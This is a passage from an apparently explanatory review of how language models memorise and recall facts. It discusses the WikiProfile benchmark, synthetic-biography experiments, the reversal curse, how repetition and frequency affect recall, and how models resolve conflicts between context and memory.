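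Other text in the prompt can also affect whether a model appears to have memorised a passage. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) compares prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens, each given alone and after a retrieved text. With longer prefixes, the memorised continuation became more probable and the retrieved text made less difference. The set of passages that a model appeared to have memorised depended more on the preceding text when the prefix was short.

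### Why reciting a text isn't answering a question about it

All of these tests give the model part of the original text. People asking questions usually don't have that text, so the model has to recall the fact from a few words that may never have appeared next to it in training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that a model can complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" and still fail to answer which city he was born in.

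This is hard to study with a model trained on the web, because the training data may include the question itself. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They wrote a six-sentence biography for each person and trained small models on all the biographies. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on the other half. The training data included biographies of the people in the test but no questions about them. Almost all the attributes were random and independent, so a model couldn't work one out from another. *How do language models learn facts?* adapts the same biographies because this independence makes it possible to study recall separately from reasoning.

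When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the models memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. But they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Much of that came from questions about birth dates, which always followed the person's name directly in the biographies. The models answered 33% of those correctly. More training didn't help, since a model with 682 million parameters still failed after 1,350 passes over the biographies. The question format wasn't the obstacle either, because fully fine-tuned models answered almost perfectly about the people whose questions they had trained on.

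Changing the biographies made the facts recallable.

| Biographies in training, per person | Correct answers about people in the test half |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five in different wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five in different wordings, with sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

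Allen-Zhu and Li explain the difference by looking at where the model stores each fact. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a person's attributes from the model's activations at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the probe predicted the employer with only about 2% accuracy until the word just before it, where accuracy rose to almost 100%. The model seemed to have tied the employer to everything before it, learning something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta". A question that gives only the name leaves out most of that information. With five varied and shuffled biographies, the probe could predict nearly every attribute from the name onwards. When the sentences move around, the name is the only cue that is always there, so the model learns to use it.

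Two other changes improved recall without rewording the biography in question. When the researchers mixed questions about half the people into the original training, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even though each person had only one biography. When they gave some people ("celebrities") varied biographies, the models also answered more questions correctly about people who had only one. Whether a model can recall a fact therefore depends partly on how other facts appear in its training data.

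These models were small and had been pretrained only on biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li reconcile their result with the success of commercial chatbots by pointing out that a large corpus states most well-known facts in many ways. Warsaw is therefore unlikely to have this problem. The schoolteacher's maiden name, which appears on one page, might, although the celebrity effect suggests that a model trained on many varied life stories would do better than these models did. Counting how often a corpus repeats one text isn't enough to show that a model can recall its facts, since after 1,350 passes over the same biography these models still couldn't answer questions about most of the facts in it.

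### Facts that come out in one direction

Recall can also depend on which half of the fact appears in the question. Berglund and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't give A when asked about B, a failure known as the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues illustrate it with the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to name the club when asked where Oasis played their first gig, yet fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

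One explanation is the training objective. A sentence that names Oasis and then the Boardwalk trains the model to predict the club from the band, but not the band from the club, because the band's name comes first. Calderon and colleagues note that other researchers attribute the curse to how training unfolds or to imbalances in the data. Under any of these explanations, widely repeated facts should be less affected, because many texts state them in both orders. For a fact that the corpus states once, a failed closed-book question may show only that the question reversed the order in which the fact was stated.

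### WikiProfile: separating missing facts from inaccessible ones

In February 2026, Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion in Israel published WikiProfile, a benchmark that applies their definitions of encoding and knowledge to commercial models. It has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten tasks per fact. One fact comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish group that three former members of the band Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

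| Tasks | What the model gets | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article's text up to just before Paterson's name | Encoding |
| Contextual question | The same text, then a question asking for the bassist's name | Encoding |
| Two direct questions | Only a question asking for the bassist, in two phrasings | Knowledge |
| Two reverse questions | Only a question asking which band Paterson helped to form, in two phrasings | Knowledge |
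| Four multiple-choice questions | The direct and reverse questions with four possible answers | Recognition |

The researchers tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families and collected eight responses to each task. Another model graded the responses, and a second grader agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample. With the threshold at one half, a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either encoding task, and as knowing it only if it passes all four knowledge questions.

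They measured encoding without "thinking" (writing out intermediate steps before the answer) and knowledge both with and without it. Whatever a model writes while thinking becomes part of its context. But if nobody has supplied supporting text, that content still comes from the parameters, so the answer is still memory-based.

Every fact then falls into one of five groups. An encoding failure is neither encoded nor known. A recall failure is encoded, but the model doesn't know it even with thinking. Two more groups are encoded facts that the model recalls directly and encoded facts that it recalls only with thinking. In the fifth group, inference without encoding, the model fails both encoding tasks but answers all four questions correctly with thinking. The table gives the percentage of facts in each group for five of the models.

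| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma3-1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 25.8% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 33.7%. In the Gemma family, larger models had far fewer encoding failures, and recall failures made up a larger share of their remaining failures. Calderon and colleagues conclude that many errors in strong models come from failing to recall encoded facts ("lost keys") rather than from never having encoded them ("empty shelves").

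Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the fifth of pages with the fewest views and 99.5% of facts from the fifth with the most. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rarely viewed ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

Reverse questions were harder too. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. The disadvantage disappeared with multiple choice, where reverse questions were easier for nine of the 13 models. So the models could often recognise an answer they couldn't produce, which suggests that they had learned some link in both directions.

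The phrasing of the question made no detectable difference in 104 statistical tests. Wording mattered a great deal in the biographies, but there it was the wording of the training data that varied. Models trained on several phrasings of these Wikipedia facts could be expected to handle a reworded question.

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Models built to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they didn't encode. GPT-5 gained 19 points from thinking on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

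Calderon and colleagues found that models built for thinking became correct more consistently when they thought. Trying a wider range of answers wouldn't explain this, because it would only raise the chance of at least one correct response in eight. The Gemma models, which thought only because the prompt told them to, became less consistent. The researchers believe thinking mainly helps a model reach a fact it already holds, though they can't fully rule out that the model infers some answers from other facts.

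Such answers would be easiest to see in the category of inference without encoding. The researchers imagine a model that doesn't encode where Oasis first played but knows that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands performed. The model could guess the right answer from those two facts. The group is small, at 3.2% or less in every model, but WikiProfile isn't designed to estimate how common such answers are. The researchers chose facts that would be hard to guess, and a model had to pass all four questions to count. Some of these facts may also be stored in a form that the two encoding tasks missed. The category only shows that the model failed to reproduce the fact, and training text may still have stated it.

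### How much comes from the scoring rule

A model must pass four tasks out of four to count as knowing a fact, but only at least one of two to count as encoding it, so the two figures would differ even if reciting a fact and answering a question about it were equally hard. Suppose a model passes each task independently with probability 0.9. It encodes a fact with probability $1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$ and knows it with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. These numbers are close to the results for the strongest models, even though the hypothetical model has no special difficulty with recall.

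Real tasks about the same fact aren't independent. A model that misses one phrasing of a question is likely to miss the other, and if the results always agreed, both figures in this example would be 90%. The scoring rule therefore accounts for some of the reported gap, but probably not all of it. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded but all four questions for only about 65%, which gives a sense of how much the rule matters. Calderon and colleagues checked that their conclusions hold with stricter and looser thresholds for passing a task, but that check doesn't address the effect of the number of tasks a model must pass.

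The same problem affects part of the result about rare facts. If the chance of passing each task is 0.95 for popular facts and 0.85 for rare ones, and the tasks are again independent, the rule produces this pattern:

| | Encoded (at least one of two) | Known (all four) |
|---|---|---|
| Popular facts | 99.8% | 81% |
| Rare facts | 97.8% | 52% |
| Gap in percentage points | 2 | 29 |

A single difference in difficulty can thus produce both a narrow gap in encoding and a wide gap in recall. The simpler finding that models recall rare facts less often than popular ones still holds, because both groups faced the same four questions under the same rule. The further claim that the trouble with rare facts lies much more in recall than in encoding needs other evidence.

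The comparison of direct and reverse questions is more reliable. Each direction has two questions, and a model must pass both, including in the multiple-choice versions. Looking only at encoded facts could favour the direct questions, because the encoding tasks ask for the same answer, but the researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on all the facts. The wrong options could still have been easier to eliminate in the reverse multiple-choice questions, which would also help to explain why models did so well on them.

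The benefit of thinking also holds, because each model answered the same four questions with and without it. But the recovery rate of 40% to 65% is probably somewhat too high, because with only eight responses per question, some borderline facts will fail on one run and pass on the next whether or not the model thinks. The researchers acknowledge that some facts also became unknown when thinking was on.

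A fairer measure of the recall gap would compare the contextual question with the direct question. Both ask for the same answer in nearly the same words, but the contextual question starts with Wikipedia text, which is the main difference between them. Each would count as one task, so the scoring rule couldn't create a gap. The comparison would show how much a model's answers depend on having the original wording in the prompt, although that text could also contain clues that help the model guess.

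These results don't establish what was in the models' training data. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers very probably train on it, but they had no access to the commercial models' training data and didn't search any corpus. An encoding failure could mean that the model didn't retain a fact from its training data, or that the fact was never there. At least one question concerns a fossil that a museum received on loan in December 2024, after which some models' training data may not extend. Page views are also only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data. Running the same ten tasks on OLMo 2 would avoid these problems, because anyone can search its training data for each fact.

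## How repetition raises the chance of recall

Researchers who control or can search a model's training data can measure the effect of repetition more directly than they could with Wikipedia page views. Most of them test closed-book recall.

### Gains and losses during training

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked individual facts through training one update at a time. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that the facts could not have appeared in the model's earlier training data. They then resumed training OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2, from saved copies and added the passages to its normal training data. They inserted forty passages ten times word for word, 100 updates apart. They inserted another forty ten times with different wording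 each time, and the last forty only once. Training then continued on ordinary text for 1,500 more updates.

Each passage came with 15 test sentences that lacked their final words. Five were copied from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine several statements. One copied sentence ends "underwent significant political reform under", and the missing words are "Zorgon's leadership". After every update, the researchers recorded the log-probability of the missing words.

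The log-probability rose over the few updates after each exposure, then fell as the model trained on other text. If the passage came back before the gain had disappeared, the next rise started from a higher level. Sentences copied from the passage gained the most, and sentences that combined its facts gained the least. The first exposure added the most, and each later one added a roughly constant amount. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one, but a copy that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had trained on 170 billion.

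The losses followed a regular pattern too. Let $R(t)$ be the share of the gain that remains $t$ updates after the last peak. Then

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1},$$

so the model loses the same share of the original gain each time the number of updates multiplies by ten. For the larger model, $a$ was between 0.14 and 0.26. At 0.25, the value for copied sentences midway through training, a quarter of the gain disappears between update 10 and update 100, and another quarter by update 1,000. If the line continues, nothing is left after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 updates. Chang and colleagues infer that there is a "learnability threshold". If a fact's appearances are further apart than this, the gains never add up, however long training lasts.

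The fitted line roughly shows the balance for facts of different frequency. For simplicity, the table assumes that every exposure adds the same amount, which fades independently at this rate.

| Updates between appearances | Gain left just before the next appearance (one exposure = 1) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 |
| 30,000 | 0 |

When a fact appears every 1,000 updates, the model still retains some of what it learned from earlier appearances, so the gains add up. If the fact appears only every 10,000 updates, the model loses almost all of each gain before the next appearance. The gain in the top row would stop growing well before 27, because a probability can't exceed 1.

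The threshold is much less certain than the rise and fall. The researchers measured the gains fading over about 6 billion tokens and extrapolated to 105 billion. Their other estimates for the larger model ranged from about 70 billion to more than a trillion tokens, and training with smaller batches made the threshold dozens of times shorter. They also expect the threshold to depend on how many related or conflicting facts the corpus contains.

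Recall depends on how varied the wording is as well as on the number of repetitions. Ten identical copies raised the log-probability more than ten paraphrases did, but that gain faded faster, and the two groups had reached similar levels by the end of the experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments give stronger evidence that variety helps, since their models could answer questions reliably only after training on varied versions. Counting fifty copies of one press release as fifty independent reports will therefore overestimate how well the model can recall the fact.

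Chang and colleagues measured probabilities and did not check which answers the model produced. With greedy decoding, if "Kraków" has a probability of 0.10, raising "Warsaw" from 0.01 to 0.05 leaves the answer wrong, but raising it from 0.09 to 0.11 corrects it. A steady rise in probability can therefore change recall fairly suddenly.

### Counting the documents behind a question

The best-known evidence on recall itself comes from an older paper, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted how many training documents were relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. Searching the 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

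Accuracy rose steeply with the number of documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Counting all documents that mention the subject, or all that mention the answer, predicted accuracy less well. When a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count correlated with accuracy.

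Kandpal and colleagues used human annotators to test whether rare questions, those with few relevant documents, are inherently harder. The annotators did best on the rarest questions, but they could read the supporting text, so their scores show only that rare questions are no harder to understand.

A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers first trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus. They then sampled questions from each frequency range, deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original corpus. It barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model already got most of those wrong. For these rare facts, presence in the training data had made almost no difference to recall.

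Mallen and colleagues (2022) studied the same relationship at about the same time with a question set called PopQA. They used a subject's popularity on Wikipedia as a stand-in for frequency and, according to Kandpal and colleagues, also found a strong correlation with accuracy. Popularity is a cruder measure than a document count, but measuring it doesn't require access to the corpus. Someone who can't search a model's training data could also count documents in a public corpus. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked the questions by document count in five corpora, the rankings correlated closely (0.87 to 0.97).

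These counts still include documents that don't state the fact. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions. A third contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest were no use. A question with a count of 30 might therefore have about ten documents that state the answer.

### A curve for model size and frequency

Larger models need fewer repetitions. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tried to describe the effects of size and frequency with one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "health" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". An automated service checked details of the 8,913 references they returned, such as title, authors and year, against online catalogues. Each reference got a score between 0 and 1 for accuracy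 and relevance.

They fitted the formula to 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. These are all dense models, which use every parameter for every token. The predicted score $q$ is

$$q = \sigma\big(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly literature. The function $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0, steep in the middle and flat again near 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts 0.58 for climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and 0.15 for rural school dropout prevention, with 32.

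Smith and colleagues explain the formula by proposing that a model stores more facts than it has separate dimensions for, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. Frequent facts leave a stronger signal, and larger models have less interference. The researchers present this as an interpretation that fits the data, and other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

The curve's shape determines how much another exposure helps. Its slope is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ here is the chance of recalling a fact, and it is steepest at $q = 0.5$. As an example with invented numbers, suppose three models of different sizes have each seen a fact once, and a second exposure adds 0.5 to $z$ in each.

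| Model | Chance of recall after one exposure | After two | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 3.3% | +1.3 |
| Medium | 50% | 62.2% | +12.2 |
| Large | 98% | 98.8% | +0.8 |

The same second page hardly helps the small model, which is still far from recalling the fact, or the large one, which could already recall it. Each further exposure also adds less to $z$ than the one before, because the formula uses the logarithm of the count. Going from one exposure to two adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

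In the fitted model, doubling a topic's literature adds only 0.14 to $z$. This probably understates the effect of repeating a single fact, because new papers on a topic mostly add new facts and references. Citation counts are a closer measure of repetition. The references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model could recall papers that are cited less often.

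Model size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variance in scores across the 16 models. Size alone explains 42%, and frequency adds 18 points. The paper also reports 74% to 94% within model families, but these figures come from only three to six models per family and seem to relate average score to size alone. A straight line will often fit three points well, so the pooled 60% is more informative. Frequency also mattered beyond those families, since 37 of the 38 models scored better on topics with more literature.

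The study has other limits. Smith and colleagues had no access to any model's training data, and their results are correlational. The references came from the models' own output, which probably over-represented well-known papers, so the score doesn't measure the chance of recalling a given reference. Smith also co-founded the checking service, though his co-authors validated it without him, and it never passed a reference that the human reviewers had judged fake.

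The failures at the bottom of the curve also came from the parameters. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B listed a first author named Smith on all 24 topics. The models drew on a famous title or a common surname. Finding *Polyarchy* in the training data would show that the model had seen it in training, but the reference could still be wrong.

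### Right answers from frequent company

A model can also give the right answer because two names often appear together, without having learned how they are related. If "Poland" appears with "Warsaw" more than with any other city, a model that always picks the city that appears most often with a country will name Poland's capital correctly. It will also give "Warsaw" as Poland's largest seaport, when the correct answer is Gdańsk.

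Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated how much models rely on this shortcut. They tested 32 models from the BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa families, which fill in a missing word. For each subject, they compared the two candidate answers that appear with it most often. The browser Safari, for instance, appears in the same sentence as Apple 269 times and as Google 256 times. They used sentences that state the relation, such as "Safari is a product of", and others that call for the same kind of answer but mean something else, such as "Safari was sold to". A model that favours Apple in both is ignoring what the sentence means.

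Retraining the models on altered data would have been too expensive, so the researchers estimated the effect statistically. They drew a graph of what they believed influences what, from the facts in the world to the model's prediction, and used it to decide which other variables to hold constant. If $X$ is whether a word is the subject's top companion, $Y$ is whether the model predicts that word, and $Z$ stands for those other variables, the estimate uses

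$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_{z} P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

The term $do(X)$ means setting $X$ by intervention rather than observing it. The effect is the difference between this probability when the word is the top companion and when it is not.

Being the top companion raised a word's chance of being predicted by BERT-base by 18.5 percentage points, while having the exact sentence in the training data raised it by only about 3 points. In 25 versions of BERT trained with different random seeds, the companion effect averaged 17.8 points, and in untrained models it was close to zero. The effect also varied by relation, from about 2 points for places of birth to 58 for capitals. In RoBERTa, it was only 5.8 points, but being the answer that most often accompanied a given phrase raised a word's chance by 16.6 points.

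The estimates are causal only if the graph includes everything that affects both the counts and the predictions, which nobody can verify from the data. The models are small and old by current standards. BERT completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France", a mistake that current chatbots are much less likely to make, so the effect is probably a different size in current models.

Kandpal and colleagues counted documents in which the subject and the answer appear together, the same kind of statistic that Elazar and colleagues found models using as a shortcut. Deleting those documents removed both the ones that stated the fact and the ones that only mentioned the subject and the answer together. The retraining experiment therefore shows that the documents caused the higher accuracy, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from those that stated the fact.

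### Rare facts that a model recalls anyway

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model about 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each language, they counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer as spelled in that language. Across all the languages, the chance of correct recall rose almost linearly with the logarithm of this count (correlation 0.93). The relationship was already strong after about 125 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the way through the training they studied. Some correct answers still concerned facts with low counts.

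That correlation describes the chance of recall at each frequency, but predicting whether the model will recall an individual fact is harder. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the frequency cut-off that best separated recalled facts from the rest. The accuracy of this cut-off alone ranged from 60% in Spanish to 84% in Greek. In English, the cut-off was 108 documents and the accuracy was 82%. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so guessing "recalled" every time would have been almost as accurate.

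The errors included many facts that the model recalled even though their count was below the cut-off. There were 7 of these in English, 384 in Catalan and 330 in Russian. Liu and colleagues attribute them mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. The model's internal representation of a question about a rare fact was more similar to that of the English version when the model answered correctly than when it answered wrongly.

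Transfer probably doesn't explain all of these cases. They were most common for relations with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is in, where a model can guess well without having learned the fact in any language. In the other cases, the fact was rare only in the language of the question. Counting "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" only on Catalan pages leaves out most of the text the model could have learned it from.

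### What a membership label leaves out

A yes-or-no label is the same for a fact that the corpus states once and one that it states ten thousand times. Suppose an auditor has 100 trivia questions, half with about 10 relevant documents and half with about 10,000. BLOOM answers them at the rates that Kandpal and colleagues measured, which are 25% for the first half and, for the second, a rate taken here as 55%. All 100 questions are labeled "seen", so from the label alone the auditor's best estimate is a 40% chance of recall for each. With the document counts, the auditor can use the separate rate for each half.

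It isn't unusual for a model to have a low chance of recalling text it saw in training. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that supplying models with passages from their own training data gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of supplying new passages, which suggests that the models couldn't recall much of what they had seen.

The number of relevant training documents doesn't establish whether a model can recall a particular fact. BLOOM missed well over a third of the questions even when each had 10,000 relevant documents. Two facts with the same count can differ in how many of the documents state them, how varied the wording is, how recently the model trained on them and how often they appear in other languages. An auditor who knew the exact count could better estimate the chance that the model can recall a fact, but would still have to test the model to find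 out whether it does.

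## Facts seen many times but answered from the context

A model that can recall a fact doesn't always use it when the prompt gives a different value. Researchers study this with substitution conflicts. For example, a prompt might say that London is Poland's capital and then ask what Poland's capital is.

### Why the closed-book question has to come first

An answer of "London" doesn't show that the context overrode the model's memory, because the model may never have stored Poland's capital. A tester can rule this out by first asking each question without the context and keeping only the facts that the model gets right.

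Skipping this step can change the result a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can recall 20 facts out of 100. In the conflict test it gives the prompt's false value for all 80 facts it can't recall and for half of the 20 it can. Its overall rate of context-based answers is

$$0.8 \times 100\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 90\%,$$

which looks like a model that nearly always follows the prompt. On the facts where memory could have supplied an answer, it followed the prompt only half the time.

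Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models on prompts containing a false statement that conflicted with a known fact. They also had each model complete plain sentences such as "The capital of Hungary is", with no false statement before them. On these plain sentences, GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters scored 0% for book authors, so their failure to name the true author in the conflict test doesn't show whether they favoured memory or the context. For capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more, so for these facts a remembered answer did compete with the one in the context.

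Their second check is weaker. They compared the probability of the true answer with that of a wrong one when the prompt mentioned neither, and every model gave the true answer the higher probability at least half the time in every category. They take this as a sign that the parameters favour the right answer even where the model can't produce it. But choosing at random between two answers would also be right half the time, so the check doesn't show this for models near 50%.

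### Swapped names and coherent passages

Two well-known studies seem to disagree about how often models answer from the context rather than from memory. Longpre and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced the answer with another name. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that argued for the false answer throughout. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time in the first study and adopted the false answer about 96% of the time in the second.

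Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to how coherent the passages are. Swapping one name leaves the rest of the passage describing the original. If someone replaced "Warsaw" with "London" in an encyclopedia article, the text would still put the city on the Vistula, and a model could pick up the mismatch. A passage written around the false answer has no such mismatch.

The two studies used different models, three years apart, so comparing them can't establish whether the explanation is right. Fouilhé and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they used the same models and facts throughout. When they replaced the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, context-based answers became more common in all 31 models, by between 1 and 57 percentage points (the median was 19). Length alone probably doesn't explain the increase, because adding 128 tokens of unrelated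 text about plant cells raised the rate in some models and lowered it in others, by as much as 38.8 points. Still, they compared the coherent passage with one sentence, not with a passage that has a swapped name, so the result supports the explanation only indirectly.

### 62,992 questions about capitals

Yu and colleagues built 62,992 prompts by pairing each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others. They gave the prompts to GPT-2 and to Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, is public, so they could count how often its 210 million documents mention each country and each city, and how often the two appear together. They sorted the prompts into ten groups by frequency and compared the answers.

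The more often a country appeared in the Pile, the more often the models gave its real capital. They were less likely to answer with the false city from the context when it was a common one such as Beijing than when it was a rare one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models answered from memory more often, first for the most frequent countries and then, as size increased, for rarer ones.

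Yu and colleagues do not describe a closed-book check of whether the models knew the capitals. Models are less likely to have stored the capitals of rarely mentioned countries, and small models have stored fewer capitals altogether. Part of the effect of country frequency and model size may therefore reflect what the models could recall, as in closed-book tests, rather than whether they relied on memory or the context. The effect of the false city doesn't have this problem because the same countries appear with both common and rare false cities. A model's knowledge of Poland's capital is the same whether the false city is Beijing or Palikir. One possible explanation for this effect is that a model has learned a strong link between Beijing and China, which makes it less likely to name Beijing as the capital of another country.

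Pythia-1.4B gave the real capital 43% of the time and the false one 26% of the time. In most of the remaining cases it repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". A low rate of answers from memory therefore doesn't imply a correspondingly high rate of answers from the context.

### Switching the source with one attention head

Yu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that decide between the two cities. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current position. Pythia-1.4B has 384 of them, 16 in each of 24 layers. Each head adds a vector to a running total, and the model uses that total to compute a score for every possible next token. This makes it possible to calculate how far a single head $h$ favours one city over the other:

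$$\Delta_h = (u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{London}}) \cdot (W_h r_h).$$

Here $r_h$ is the head's output, $W_h$ is the matrix that maps this output into the running total, and each $u$ is the vector the model uses to score a city's token. A positive value means the head pushes the model towards Warsaw.

They calculated this for 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory and half from the context. Some heads pushed consistently in one direction, and the most useful was a "memory head" in layer 15. Multiplying the information this head carries by a negative number reverses its contribution. This alone raised context-based answers across all the prompts from 26% to 86.2% and reduced memory-based answers from 43% to 4%. (The paper's abstract gives 88% instead of 86.2%.) It also removed the effect of country and city frequency.

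The training data and the prompts were the same before and after the change, so the membership of every fact was the same too, yet the source of most answers changed. Shifting answers toward memory was harder, and strengthening the memory head raised memory-based answers only from 43% to 50%.

It is less clear that the head makes a general choice between memory and context. Its weights mostly promote place names, which suggests that it handles geography. The researchers applied the same setting to CounterFact, a set of facts on many subjects, after removing the facts that the model couldn't answer without the false statement. Answers from memory and answers from context both became rarer, and the model gave more invalid answers.

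The change also raised the number of answers beginning with "The capital of" and the country's name from 7,961 to 57,440. An answer that opens by repeating the prompt's sentence is likely to end with the prompt's city, so the head may have influenced copying as much as the choice of source. Fouilhé and colleagues add that, in later work by other researchers, memory heads and context heads could swap roles when the conflict changed slightly.

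### The same test on 31 models

In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals test with 47,299 prompts and added five other kinds of fact. They tested models with up to 32 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. The table gives the average share of memory-based answers under conflict and a score for how closely that share tracked model size. A score of 1 means that every larger model answered from memory more often than every smaller one.

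| Kind of fact | Answered from memory | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Official language of a country | 58% | 0.43 |
| Capital of a country | 30% | 0.48 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 22% | 0.80 |
| Author of a book | 18% | 0.81 |
| Headquarters of a company | 7% | 0.77 |
| Founder of a company | 7% | 0.81 |

Models answered only 30% of the capital prompts from memory, although those with at least 1.4 billion parameters could recall at least 85% of the capitals when the context didn't contradict them. The 30% includes smaller models, but the gap was at least as large in some large models. When the context contradicted the real capital, Qwen3-14B, for example, gave the real one about 1% of the time, averaged over all countries, while the assistant version of Ministral-3 14B gave it about 89% of the time.

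Larger models answer from memory more often, probably in large part because they have more to recall. The correlations are lowest for languages and capitals, the two kinds of fact that even fairly small models could recall. Size mattered much more for authors and founders, where small models had little stored.

Fouilhé and colleagues found an effect of country frequency in 17 of the 31 models. They counted a model as showing the effect if the correlation between frequency and memory-based answers was at least 0.3 and the model answered from memory at least 5 percentage points more often for the most common tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth. Pythia-12B gave the real capital 11% of the time for the rarest tenth and 75% of the time for the most common. In Qwen3-32B, the correlation was close to zero.

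Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations for the exceptions. Qwen3's developers report training it on 36 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for Pythia, so it may have learned even rarely mentioned countries well enough for frequency to stop mattering. Or the frequency measure may be wrong for Qwen3. The researchers couldn't count country names in its training data, so for every model they used how often a country's name appears in a general collection of web pages, encyclopedia articles and news. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it answered from memory so rarely in this test that frequency could make almost no difference.

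Post-training had no consistent effect either. On capitals, it lowered the share of memory-based answers by 10 points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 41 points in the assistant versions of Ministral-3. The reasoning versions of Ministral-3 were 14 points below the base models, but that comparison may be unfair because the test allowed only ten tokens per answer, which left no room for reasoning.

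### How wording changes the source

These averages depend heavily on how the question is worded. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement and changed only the question after it. Instead of "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", the prompt might end with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "The capital of Poland is" or "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

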